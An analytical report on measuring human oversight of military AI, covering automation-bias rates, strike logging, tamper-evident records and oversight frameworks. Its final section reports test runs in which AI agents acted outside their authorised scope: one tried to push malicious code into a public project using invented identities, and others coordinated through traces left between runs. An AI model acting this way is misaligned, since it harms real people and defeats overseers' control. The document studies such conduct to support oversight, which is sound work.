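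The drawbacks of transparency also vary across studies. The National Academies cite a study in which showing uncertainty increased workload, and an older one by Endsley and Kiris in which how confidence was displayed significantly affected decision time. Too much information sometimes made performance worse, depending partly on the operator's personality. The committee also found that the studies displayed widely different information. "Transparency" may mean a written reason in one experiment and a coloured bar in another, so a supplier cannot cite an average result from the literature instead of testing its own screen.

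### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) illustrates the danger of automation bias with two accidents in 2003 in which failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. Established practice had favoured the automated settings.

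*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS *Vincennes* as an example of the second. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification. The account that Wood quotes describes a poor interface, so the crew may never have clearly seen what they were rejecting.

A reviewer needs a rate for each kind of error:

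over-reliance = wrong recommendations accepted ÷ all wrong recommendations

under-reliance = right recommendations rejected ÷ all right recommendations

Suppose the software proposes 200 targets in a trial. Testers know that 180 are valid military targets and 20 are not. The officer can only approve or reject each one.

| | Officer approves | Officer rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
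| Proposal is wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| **Total** | **183** | **17** | **200** |

Her under-reliance is 9 ÷ 180, or 5 per cent, and her over-reliance is 12 ÷ 20, or 60 per cent. Her override rate, the share of all proposals that she rejects, is 17 ÷ 200, or 8.5 per cent. She and the software together reach the right decision in 171 + 8 = 179 cases, or 89.5 per cent. If the software had acted alone and struck everything on its list, it would have been right 90 per cent of the time.

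The officer slightly reduces the number of right decisions, but that measure treats a strike on the wrong building as no worse than a missed target. She prevented 8 wrongful strikes and caused 9 missed targets, so she improves the outcome if a wrongful strike is more than 1.125 (9 ÷ 8) times as bad as a missed target, which hardly anyone would dispute. She still approved 12 wrongful strikes, a serious failure that neither the 89.5 per cent nor the override rate reveals.

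The override rate is tempting because the software can log it automatically, and nobody needs to know which proposals were right. A commander might cite 8.5 per cent as proof that his officers don't simply approve everything. Here are three officers who each reject 17 of the same 200 proposals:

| | Right proposals rejected | Wrong proposals rejected | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Right decisions |
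|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer in the example | 9 | 8 | 5% | 60% | 89.5% |
| Careful officer | 0 | 17 | 0% | 15% | 98.5% |
| Officer who rejects almost at random | 15 | 2 | 8.3% | 90% | 83.5% |

All three officers have an override rate of 8.5 per cent, so their commanders could report the same figure for each of them. The careful officer finds nearly every bad target, but the last one approves 92 per cent of right proposals and 90 per cent of wrong ones, so she can barely tell them apart.

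A low override rate isn't necessarily bad. If the software were right 199 times in 200, an officer who made no mistakes would reject only 0.5% of its proposals and might appear to be approving them without checking. A change in the rate over time is a reason to investigate, because the software may have got worse or the officers may have become tired, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

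Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who rightly rejects a recommendation may replace it with something equally wrong. The operator in the example can only approve or reject a recommendation. If she could also choose another building, the tester would have to score both her rejection and her choice.

The over-reliance figure is also imprecise. The officer accepted 12 of only 20 wrong proposals, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. Testers could narrow it by planting more errors, but a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A trial full of planted errors would therefore make the officer more alert, and her over-reliance would look lower than it would be on an ordinary day. It may be better to run a longer trial with few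 errors, or to pool results from several officers while still checking for individuals who accept everything.

### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

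In most rounds, an adviser then gave its own identification, and the participant could switch to that answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and whether its answer was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

People switched their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the estimated probability of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely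 to switch in harder rounds, and about one point less likely for each additional question they had answered correctly during practice.

This outcome has the same weakness as the override rate, because it counts a participant who switched to a correct answer the same as one who switched to a wrong answer. The most experienced group may have been better at spotting bad advice or just more stubborn. The curve shows who changes their mind, so calling it an automation bias curve overstates what was measured.

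Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point, this time separating trials with right advice from those with wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures include trials with right advice, where nobody could make this error. For trials with wrong advice, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Only the estimates for wrong advice can be compared with the over-reliance rate in the invented trial, and the comparison is loose because they count just the people who changed their answer.

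The same study reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials for both groups, which seems too high. The 702 participants each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions used an AI adviser, which would give about 1,560 trials with AI advice. The published total is 1,592, so it appears to include trials in which the adviser agreed with the participant's first answer. Because the study counted advice as followed only when participants switched answers, a cadet who was right, heard the algorithm agree and kept her answer would count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

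The difference in over-reliance is more convincing, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing. The cadets also volunteered, received a small course credit and took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably helped but say they cannot prove it. In Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026), Horowitz said the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

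The cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59 on a trust questionnaire scored from 0 to 1, but the public was about twice as likely to adopt a wrong answer. A reviewer who had only the questionnaire results would have missed that difference.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets' behaviour is sensible, but the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy in the experiment. A supplier's false claim about testing could presumably sway the cadets just as easily.

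Defense One misleadingly describes the adviser as a chatbot. Participants received a single identification from something labelled an algorithm and could not ask it anything. A language model that justifies its answer when an officer questions it might be more persuasive, or contradictions in its replies might reveal its errors. To find out, testers would have to let officers question a model that is sometimes wrong and measure over-reliance before and after the conversation.

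*Black Box Warfare* (2026) did not find the automation bias that people usually fear. The study used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, writes that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this gap. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

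The participants and the interface make this study much more relevant to the officer's case than aircraft pictures are. But a difference in approvals between two sources measures a preference for one of them, and whether closing the gap is an improvement depends on which strikes deserved approval. The National Academies cite research in which explanations increased trust even when they contained no meaningful information, so the added detail may have raised approvals of sound and unsound targets alike. That would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. A follow-up could plant known errors in the replica and report the rates of under-reliance and over-reliance separately.

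People may also disregard the software. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a project that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, rather than surveying them. The results suggest that people do not always give weight to a tool's data, contrary to what most researchers had assumed. If testers count only the errors that operators reject, ignoring the tool can look like healthy scepticism. To tell the two apart, testers need a comparison group without the tool, or they can ask participants to decide before seeing the recommendation, as Horowitz and Kahn did.

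Asking participants for an answer first also makes them do some thinking of their own before they see the software's proposal. Officers who see the proposal before forming a view may well rely on it more than these participants did.

### From the simulator to combat

Some of the evidence comes from very small groups of students. Xu and colleagues used 12 undergraduates in their first experiment on how people supervise several autonomous agents at once. A sample that small can reveal a large effect on workload, but it provides little evidence about how a tired sergeant will behave after months of using a system. West Point cadets are closer to the eventual users, and Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers.

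The tasks are also unusually clear. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants had a guide to the identifying features and could check the advice themselves. The officer has no similar way to check whether the man who owned a phone last month still has it. Over-reliance may be higher when advice is hard to check, and it will be harder to measure because testers may not know the answer either.

A system that does well in a trial may also do worse in the field. Schraagen warns in *Bounded Autonomy* of the gap between a demonstration under idealised conditions and actual use, and quotes an argument that war destroys the stable conditions on which AI depends. Suppose the software in the invented trial is now right about only 140 of 200 proposals, while the officer still accepts 95 per cent of right ones and 60 per cent of wrong ones. She now approves 36 wrongful strikes instead of 12, although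 her judgment is no worse than before. She and the software together are right 78.5 per cent of the time, against 70 per cent for the software alone. A report that gave only this comparison would show her oversight adding more value than before, even though wrongful strikes had tripled.

Operators can also lose the display in combat. In a human-factors annex to its report on trustworthy AI, the European Defence Agency imagines a drone operator using a new autonomous attack mode for only the third time in the field. Enemy armoured vehicles are approaching through dust, and jamming may cut her link to the drone. She can steer it by hand and risk losing it, or let it finish the attack on its own.

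The operator switches on the drone's autonomous mode, and the video fails several hundred metres from the target. She can no longer see what the drone is doing or call it off. She only learns that it hit the vehicle because a teammate is watching the feed from another aircraft.

Testers should cut the operator's feed without warning during the simulation and ask what she thinks the drone will do if it loses the target, since her decision to launch depended on that. Pausing the simulation while her screen still works would miss the hardest part of the task. Before she commits, the annex suggests giving her an estimate of how likely the drone is to track and hit a target in the current conditions, which is level 3 information in Chen and colleagues' model. Testers could compare her choices with and without the estimate, in both clear air and dust, and see whether she keeps the drone under manual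 control when its chances are poor.

None of these rates measures which options the software leaves out. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a "triage trap", in which software determines which options reach a commander. An officer could correctly judge every building on her list and never learn that the software had discarded a better target in an empty field.

The aircraft experiments cannot detect this kind of error, because participants always gave their own answer before receiving any advice. Kahn and colleagues call the equivalent failure an error of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system gave no prompt. Testing for it requires a second team to search a sample of the same raw intelligence without the software. The reviewer can then count how many of the options the team found never appeared on the officer's screen, and ask the officer whether she would have chosen any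 of them.

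## Logs and records that let an action be reconstructed

Investigators of a real strike have to rely on what the system and the people around it recorded, because they don't have a script to compare events with, as testers who plant errors do. If nobody recorded what the officer's screen showed or which model version was running at the time, investigators may never recover that information.

### What a record has to hold

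Suppose the officer approves a strike on the lorry carrying irrigation pipes, which the classifier took for a missile launcher. To reconstruct what happened, an investigator needs six kinds of record:

| Record | In the lorry case | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | The drone image, with its time and place | Whether the image was poor or the software misread a good one |
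| Software and model version | The classifier as last retrained, with its settings | Whether the weapons reviewers examined the same model |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 0.9, against a threshold of 0.5 | How close the lorry came to staying off the list |
| What the operator saw | The screen, with the load highlighted | Whether anything on it could have warned her |
| What the operator did | She approved the strike after 20 seconds | Whether a person ordered the attack, and how quickly |
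| Orders in force | That day's rules of engagement and restricted zones | Whether the strike was within the authorised scope |

The record should also include targets that the software considered and dropped. Otherwise, reviewers could not tell whether the software had dropped a better target, such as one in an empty field, before the officer saw it.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) describe the operator's part of the record in more detail. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* was written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers who want a ban on autonomous weapons. They would keep the video and other data shown to the operator, a camera view of her hands on the controls, and the commands that the console received. The record would also identify the operator and her commander, perhaps through physical keys needed to operate the weapon.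 Their aim is to prove that a person ordered each attack. Their list does not mention model versions or confidence scores, so the record would not show why the system presented a target to the operator.

### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on the flight recorder. Larger aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and modern recorders store more than 1,000 measurements. Winfield and Jirotka argue that people trust airliners partly because air accident investigations are robust and publicly visible, so they want to copy the investigations as well as the recorder.

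*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. The draft covers robots that interact with people, such as care robots, but not weapons. The recorder collects data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision software, and stamps every record with the date and time. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect the robot's behaviour. According to the draft, a robot that answered "why did you do that?" from its own log would break this rule. The separation matters even more for software agents that might alter their logs.

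The draft includes a sample record from a wheeled robot with eight infrared sensors. Six of them read 0.05, and the other two read 0.23 and 0.15. The robot turns left, and the record's decision field lists the reason as "obstacle detected", which an investigator can check against the readings.

A military version would have to be much stricter. The draft makes nearly all the operational data optional, including sensor readings, commands and decisions, and a maker who records decisions may leave the reason blank. That flexibility suits a standard for many kinds of robot, but a weapon's supplier could comply with an almost empty log. The draft also requires the version number of the recorder but not of the robot. It provides only one record for such details, so if a drone received a new model between two flights, the log might not show which model was in use on each flight.

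The recording rate also needs attention. The draft's suggested default is to record movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and camera images every 10 seconds, or less often if the robot moves slowly. A drone flying at 40 metres a second would travel 80 metres between position records and 400 metres between images.

### Measuring the quality of a log

A reviewer can measure how much of the required record exists:

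completeness = required records found in the log ÷ required records that should exist

The log cannot show how many records it should contain, because missing records do not appear in it. To find that number, testers need a staged exercise in which they track events independently. Suppose an exercise has 50 proposals, each requiring all six kinds of record, and the log contains 285 of the 300 records. Completeness is 95 per cent. If the 15 missing records belong to 15 different proposals, only 35 of the 50 proposals (70 per cent) have a full record. If they all belong to the same three proposals, 47 of the 50 (94 per cent) do. The reviewer should therefore ask for the share of actions with a full record as well as the completeness figure.

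Logging systems usually protect records against alteration with a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing one bit of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. The ethical black box uses a weaker safeguard, a non-cryptographic checksum. It would catch accidental damage, but someone who edited a record could compute a new checksum to match.

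Gubrud and Altmann would keep the hashes out of the record-keeper's hands. Their scheme for remotely controlled weapons relies on "glass boxes", devices whose design anyone may inspect:

1. The console saves the record of an attack and computes its hash.
2. A glass box on the console stores the hash with the time of the command to attack.
3. It sends both to a second glass box on the weapon, which separately notes when the weapon fired.
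4. Inspectors from an international organisation collect the hashes periodically, while the state keeps the records.
5. If someone questions the attack, the state hands over the record, and the inspectors compute its hash again and compare the two.

There is no such organisation yet, but a defence ministry could give the hashes to its own inspectorate. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests hashing the system's software in the same way, so that inspectors can later check whether it has changed. Testers can measure the protection by changing, deleting and inserting records in a copy of the log and counting how many of the changes the check reveals. A hash proves only that nobody has changed a record since the program sealed it, so a record that was false from the start will pass the check.

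Investigators also need to know how closely the clocks agree. They can be sure which of two events came first only if the time stamps differ by more than the clocks could. Suppose the logs show that a phone record reached the software at 9.14 and the officer approved the strike at 9.16. If the clocks may differ by three minutes, she may have approved it before the record arrived. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the command must come before the shot. If the weapon's clock were two seconds slow, a shot fired one second after the command would appear to come before it, and a remotely controlled attack would look autonomous.

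The draft standard for the ethical black box has a separate field for the robot's own clock, but its sample log still contains an apparent timing error. A "Halt" command and a "Run" command have the same time stamp, although the "Run" command appears among records from about ten seconds later. This is presumably a copying mistake, but in a real log it would look as if someone had given the robot contradictory orders at the same instant.

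The retention period is the time before new data overwrites old data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) gives 17 to 25 hours for a typical flight recorder and as little as 30 seconds for one in a car. A drone's retention period is its memory divided by its recording rate. Video at 5 megabits a second uses about 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so 64 gigabytes would last about 28 hours. That is long enough if the crew copies the data after every flight, but not if nobody does and a report of civilian deaths arrives three weeks later. A reviewer should also check how long the copies are kept. The copies should include the intelligence behind a target, since a mistake about a phone number may date from weeks before the strike.

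The most demanding measure is how long an independent team needs to reconstruct a staged event from the records alone. Teams that never find the answer have no finishing time, so averaging only the successful times would make the log look better than it is. A better measure is the share of events that teams reconstruct correctly within a fixed time, such as 7 out of 10 within two days. The draft standard sets no time limit. A sensible limit depends on the purpose, because a commander who wants to use the same software tomorrow needs an answer sooner than a court does.

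### The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework

A log is useful for oversight only if someone has decided what to check in it. The Comprehensive Human Oversight Framework, which Ilse Verdiesen developed with colleagues in the Netherlands, sets out where those checks belong. It divides oversight into three layers. The governance layer covers the institutions that supervise people, the socio-technical layer covers who can influence whose behaviour, and the technical layer covers how the system keeps its own output close to its goal. The framework divides each layer into the periods before, during and after deployment.

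Schipper (2025), in *Ethical Oversight Under Fire*, a master's thesis at Radboud University, applies the framework to autonomous weapons in the Dutch army. In simplified form, the nine boxes look like this:

| | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review and rules of engagement | **Gap:** no independent body watches the system | A review establishes what happened and who answers for it |
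| Socio-technical | Training and procedures | **Gap:** people set the goal, but the system chooses its actions | Lessons go into training and doctrine |
| Technical | Requirements and tests | The system compares its behaviour with its goals and limits | Logs and model versions provide the evidence |

*Integrating Comprehensive Human Oversight in Drone Deployment* (Verdiesen, Aler Tubella and Dignum, 2021) aims to fill the two gaps with the Glass Box method, which is unrelated to Gubrud and Altmann's similarly named device. The method checks only what people can observe from outside the drone, because manufacturers often keep their software secret and the people who use the checks may not be programmers.

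The method begins with an interpretation stage. Operators, lawyers and others involved in the deployment turn a value, such as lawfulness, into norms that require or forbid something. They break each norm down until they reach testable requirements. Meeting a requirement "counts as" fulfilling the norm above it, but only in a stated context, so they repeat the stage when the area of operations or the purpose changes.

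In the observation stage, a person or a program tests each requirement and reports whether the drone and its operators met it. The requirements cover the operators because a missing approval can matter as much as a wrong turn. Some tests have a yes-or-no answer, while others need statistics. If a test takes so long that it delays operations, the organisation may run it at random intervals or rewrite the requirement. Verdiesen and colleagues add a review after deployment, in which some authority can hold people to account. The review's findings inform the next interpretation stage.

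### The surveillance drone

Verdiesen and colleagues apply the method to an unarmed drone that flies a surveillance mission autonomously. Three norms require the drone to stay inside its area of operations, keep out of restricted zones, and avoid a known electronic-warfare threat.

Before the flight, planners check the weather and whether they have a map, then whether they know the boundaries for all three norms. If something is missing, they request it and try again. Once these checks pass, they calculate a flight path, seek approval, and then request a drone. After the drone lands, someone compares the actual flight with the three norms and, in parallel, with the planned path. Any violation goes into a debriefing report, which the review can use.

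Verdiesen and colleagues built a computer simulation of these two procedures in Coloured Petri Nets, a modelling language in which tokens move from one state to the next when the conditions are right. They published the model, which they call a "toy example", but did not test it on a real flight or install anything on a drone. In the case they describe, a person still does the post-flight check by hand. They also took the three norms from existing Dutch military rules, skipping the step of deriving norms from values.

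In *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, Verdiesen and Dignum (2022) later returned to that step by asking two expert panels to rank what an armed drone should do on detecting people behind a rock near soldiers clearing a road. The options ranged from warning the soldiers to attacking automatically. The panels then discussed the values at stake and ranked the options again. The discussion changed how acceptable participants found some options, and trust in the weapon's decisions emerged as crucial. The study had only 12 usable responses, so it serves as a trial of the procedure and can't establish which values an armed force should adopt.

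A more serious problem is that the method does not really close the gaps during deployment. Verdiesen and colleagues assume that nobody can contact the drone in flight, and they accept that people therefore cannot oversee violations or intervene at that stage, even though the diagram places observation there. The check finds a violation after the drone lands, which is useful for accountability but too late to prevent harm, though this may be tolerable for an unarmed drone.

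The check also depends on how often the drone records its position. If it does so every 2 seconds, it could cross the corner of a restricted zone between two records and appear to have complied. The norm about electronic warfare is even harder to check, because an enemy who falsifies satellite navigation signals could make the drone log a position outside the danger area while it was inside.

### What Dutch defence staff expect from logs

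Schipper drew on eleven interviews, ten with people in or around Dutch defence and one with a Ukrainian drone commander. The army does not yet have fully operational weapons of this kind, so the interviewees mostly described what they expected.

Interviewees were optimistic about logs. One pointed out that people have "a very selective memory", especially when they may face punishment, whereas an autonomous system needs a camera anyway and can record everything it does. Interviewees wanted to feed the messages from a mission into a simulator and replay it. One also wanted a button that would send a commander the day's list of targets, with times and coordinates, and thought it would be fairly easy to build. They said investigations would also need lawyers who can read technical information and people who understand when AI systems fail.

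The kind of software mattered to the interviewees. A military programmer said that with an if-then rule, such as one that allows firing above a set recognition score, investigators can later check the decision against the images. Another interviewee said that nobody can explain how a neural network reaches its conclusion, and imagined one mistaking a school bus for a tank because of its headlights. One proposed compromise was to let neural networks recognise objects but leave the decision to fire to explicit rules. If the network misidentified an object, this would document the decision but not explain the mistake, since the rule would have correctly applied its threshold to a bad score.

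Schipper finds the framework useful for locating gaps but thinks it lacks guidance on how to fill them. He thinks the Glass Box works for rules about visible behaviour, such as staying out of a zone or aborting when confidence is low, but not for distinguishing civilians from soldiers, because an output of "launcher" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. To check how well the system makes that distinction, the army would have to test the classifier itself under realistic conditions.

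This objection is persuasive, although it applies more to authorising an attack than to investigating one. After the strike on the lorry, people on the ground may establish that it was carrying pipes, and the log would then show which output was wrong. Schipper had no access to classified material, which he says is often the most important for judging oversight in practice, so the army may have better safeguards than he could see.

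### Jamming, capture and secrecy

A drone in combat may not have the bandwidth to send its full record home, but it can store the record on board and send only a hash. A minute of video at 5 megabits a second takes up 37.5 megabytes, while a typical hash takes up 32 bytes. Investigators can use the hash to authenticate the record only if the record survives, so the hash won't help them if the drone and its data are lost.

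In *Verification Is Possible*, Altmann (2024) proposes that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack send their data to the control station just before the attack, to be stored there. This is reasonable for remotely controlled weapons, which need a working link anyway, but it fails for a weapon that continues by itself after the enemy has jammed the link, when a record would be especially valuable. Altmann says the rules for self-destroying weapons still need work and researchers should systematically study ways of cheating.

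One of the Dutch interviewees was less worried about lost recorders. He reasoned that if a machine does not return, you know the mission failed, as you would with a soldier. But a loitering munition does not return from a successful mission either, so its absence does not show what it hit. Interviewees also suggested sending a second drone to film the attack. Its video could show that the munition struck a lorry, but not what the munition's sensor detected, and the enemy could jam or shoot down both the munition and the drone.

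Even without a log, outside sensors may provide some evidence. Lawfare suggests that a reaction much faster than a human's could indicate that a weapon acted autonomously. That might help establish who or what made the decision, but it would reveal very little about why.

Making a recorder tough enough to survive a crash also makes it easier for an enemy to recover intact. Losing a glass box would do little harm because it contains only hashes and times. The full record beside it might show how the classifier works and what its sensors can detect. Engineers could encrypt the full record so that the recorder can write data but only headquarters can read it, but if the key were lost, investigators couldn't read it either.

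Altmann proposes to protect military secrets by delaying inspection. The state keeps its records, and inspectors request the originals only when they no longer matter to the fighting, perhaps months later but probably not much more than a year. The delay protects plans better than equipment, because a unit's position may be out of date within a week, while the quality of a sensor's images stays sensitive for as long as the sensor is in service. Investigators with clearance inside an armed force avoid most of the secrecy problem, provided the contract gives them access to the supplier's model. Schipper recommends that the army own the data and model versions itself.

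### A complete log without an explanation

*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that an ethical black box would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for the robots the paper discusses, which have a separate program for ethical reasoning whose internal states the box would record. It would also hold for an if-then rule written by a programmer. But it does not hold for a neural network, because a full record of the network's internal states is a huge list of numbers that nobody can read as reasons.

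Schipper borrows a distinction between formal traceability, which is knowing what a system did, and substantive traceability, which is knowing why. A log can score perfectly on every measure above and still provide only formal traceability. For example, investigators who have the image of the lorry, the model version and the score can rerun the classifier and get 0.9 again, but this does not explain the mistake. Adding a field for reasons, as IEEE 7001 does at its higher levels for investigators, helps only if those reasons accurately reflect how the model produced its output.

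Yet a complete record does let investigators look for the reason. With the exact model and image, they can replace the dirt track in the image with tarmac and run the classifier again, then test other vehicles on both surfaces to see whether the lorry was an isolated case. They cannot run these tests if the supplier has overwritten the model with an update.

Investigators cannot run an equivalent experiment on the officer. The log shows that she approved the strike after 20 seconds with the load highlighted on her screen, and a camera may show her hands on the controls. She might have studied the picture and made an honest mistake, or approved everything that morning without looking. Her other decisions could help investigators distinguish between these explanations, especially if she took 20 seconds over every proposal. Beyond that, they have to ask her and rely on the selective memory that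 the log was supposed to replace.

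## Indicators for autonomous cyber systems

An autonomous cyber system may leave only records of its actions, some of them on machines it can alter, whereas a drone strike leaves wreckage and usually some indication of whose drone it was. A reviewer needs to know whether the cyber system stayed within its authorised scope and how soon anyone would find out if it did not.

### What changes on a network

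Suppose an officer authorises a program to cut infected machines off from a base's network overnight. The program misclassifies a routine software update as an infection and isolates 20 healthy machines a second. If she takes 30 seconds to notice and stop it, it will have isolated 600 machines. At that speed, she can control the program only through the limits she set beforehand and her ability to stop it.

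One of the 600 machines is a server that the base shares with a civilian hospital. The hospital's staff see their system fail and don't know why. Their records may contain a network address at the base, but an intruder who had taken over one of the base's machines would leave the same address. The program's log could show whether the program caused the failure, unless the program has permission to edit that log.

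Lawyers have only recently begun to treat such problems together. Liivoja and Väljataga observe that the legal debates on cyber operations and on autonomous weapons have developed separately. A United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons agreed that states should consider protecting their weapons against hacking, but avoided the idea of an autonomous cyber weapon. A separate UN group on information technology noted that autonomous features could make the technology less predictable and cause mistrust, but did not conclude that they changed the legal questions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* defines software agents and worms that can operate autonomously, but does not examine the legal consequences.

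Autonomy in cyber operations is not new. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 in the control systems of an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, manipulated data there without real-time instructions from its creators. Liivoja and Väljataga write that it was arguably the first highly autonomous weapon, depending on how one defines a weapon.

Their book has separate chapters on state responsibility and command responsibility. Establishing either depends on the kind of evidence that indicators supply. State responsibility depends on proof of who acted, while command responsibility depends partly on what the commander knew, so when the first warning came and who received it can matter as much as the damage.

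### Proposals for responsible AI in military cyber operations

*On the Road to Designing Responsible AI Systems in Military Cyber Operations* (Maathuis, European Conference on Cyber Warfare and Security) offers a definition of responsible AI in the military cyber domain, where Maathuis found concrete definitions lacking. She defines it as integrating socio-ethical and legal principles, norms and values into the design, development, deployment and use of AI in military cyber systems. Under her model, military lawyers, ethicists, engineers, managers, commanders and others must determine what each system is allowed to do and what it is right for it to do.

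She warns that an intelligent cyber weapon that engages the wrong target could spread worldwide in fractions of a second and damage civilian infrastructure or the military systems of friendly and neutral countries. She argues that commanders should be held accountable for massive collateral damage to civilians if they knew or should have known that the weapon would cause it.

Maathuis recommends training in simulated operations, third-party certification, auditing, risk management and the sharing of problematic incidents. She also recommends programming the software to engage a target only when set conditions are met. Under the heading "The Tragedy of Metrics", she argues that metrics should cover the social and ethical side of an operation, including its context, its aim and human behaviour, as well as the technical, military and legal side. But she does not define any metrics, so an auditor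 who accepted all her recommendations would still have to decide what to measure.

### Five indicators

These five measures fit the problems in the officer's case. No defence ministry or standards body appears to have adopted them as a set.

| Indicator | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Out-of-scope rate | Runs with at least one action outside the authorised scope ÷ all runs |
| Independent recording | Actions recorded where the system cannot alter the record ÷ all actions |
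| Time to detection | From the first out-of-scope action until a responsible person knows of it |
| Time to stop | From detection until the last copy of the system stops acting |
| Time to notification | From the first effect on an outsider until someone tells that outsider |

The first measure requires a written scope. For the overnight program, the officer could list the machines it may isolate, the network they are on, the actions it may take and the hours when it may act. A second program could check each action against that list. Some limits, such as a rule against deceiving people, are harder to check automatically because a deceptive message can go to a permitted address at a permitted time.

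Reviewers should count a program's attempts to act outside its authorized scope, including those that fail. If a firewall blocks the program from reaching a hospital server that is off limits, the program still tried to leave its scope. A reviewer who counted only completed actions would wrongly conclude that the program had stayed within its scope on its own.

For fast systems, it is useful to report the number of actions completed before the stop alongside the stopping times. A system that acts on 20 machines a second can affect 600 machines in 30 seconds.

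### How often agents left their scope in British tests

The incidents that supply data for these measures in 2026 involved companies' AI agents, mostly during testing. None of these agents was a military system. An agent here is a language model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests such agents on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of one exercise in July 2026, using seven models. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. AISI found that in 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused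 the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

The overall rate is 10 ÷ 122, or about 8 per cent, but it differs greatly between models. AISI attributes both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to one run and all the others to Mythos 5, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an out-of-scope action | Rate | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
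| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10** | **8%** | **19** |

The five other models had no violations, but this is weak evidence that they are safe. Even if all five had the same true violation rate, 44 runs without a violation would be compatible with a rate of nearly 7 per cent. A tester needs about 300 runs without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system leaves its scope in fewer than 1 run in 100.

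That arithmetic assumes the runs are independent, and these were not. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. One violation could therefore lead to another in a different run. Testers have to remove such traces between runs to get a clean estimate. If they want to know how a group of agents behaves, they should leave the traces in place and report the group as a single case.

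Counting actions instead of runs makes the problem look more widespread than it was, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. But the rate per run counts that effort the same as a single minor lapse, so a reviewer needs both the rate and a description of the worst case.

Whether the agents broke a rule is also debatable, because nobody had specifically told them to avoid social engineering (manipulating people) or to limit their use of the open internet. AISI writes that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training (training to behave as their developers intend). Most people would agree that inventing identities to deceive a stranger was out of bounds, but a military lawyer would have a much easier case if the scope had explicitly prohibited it.

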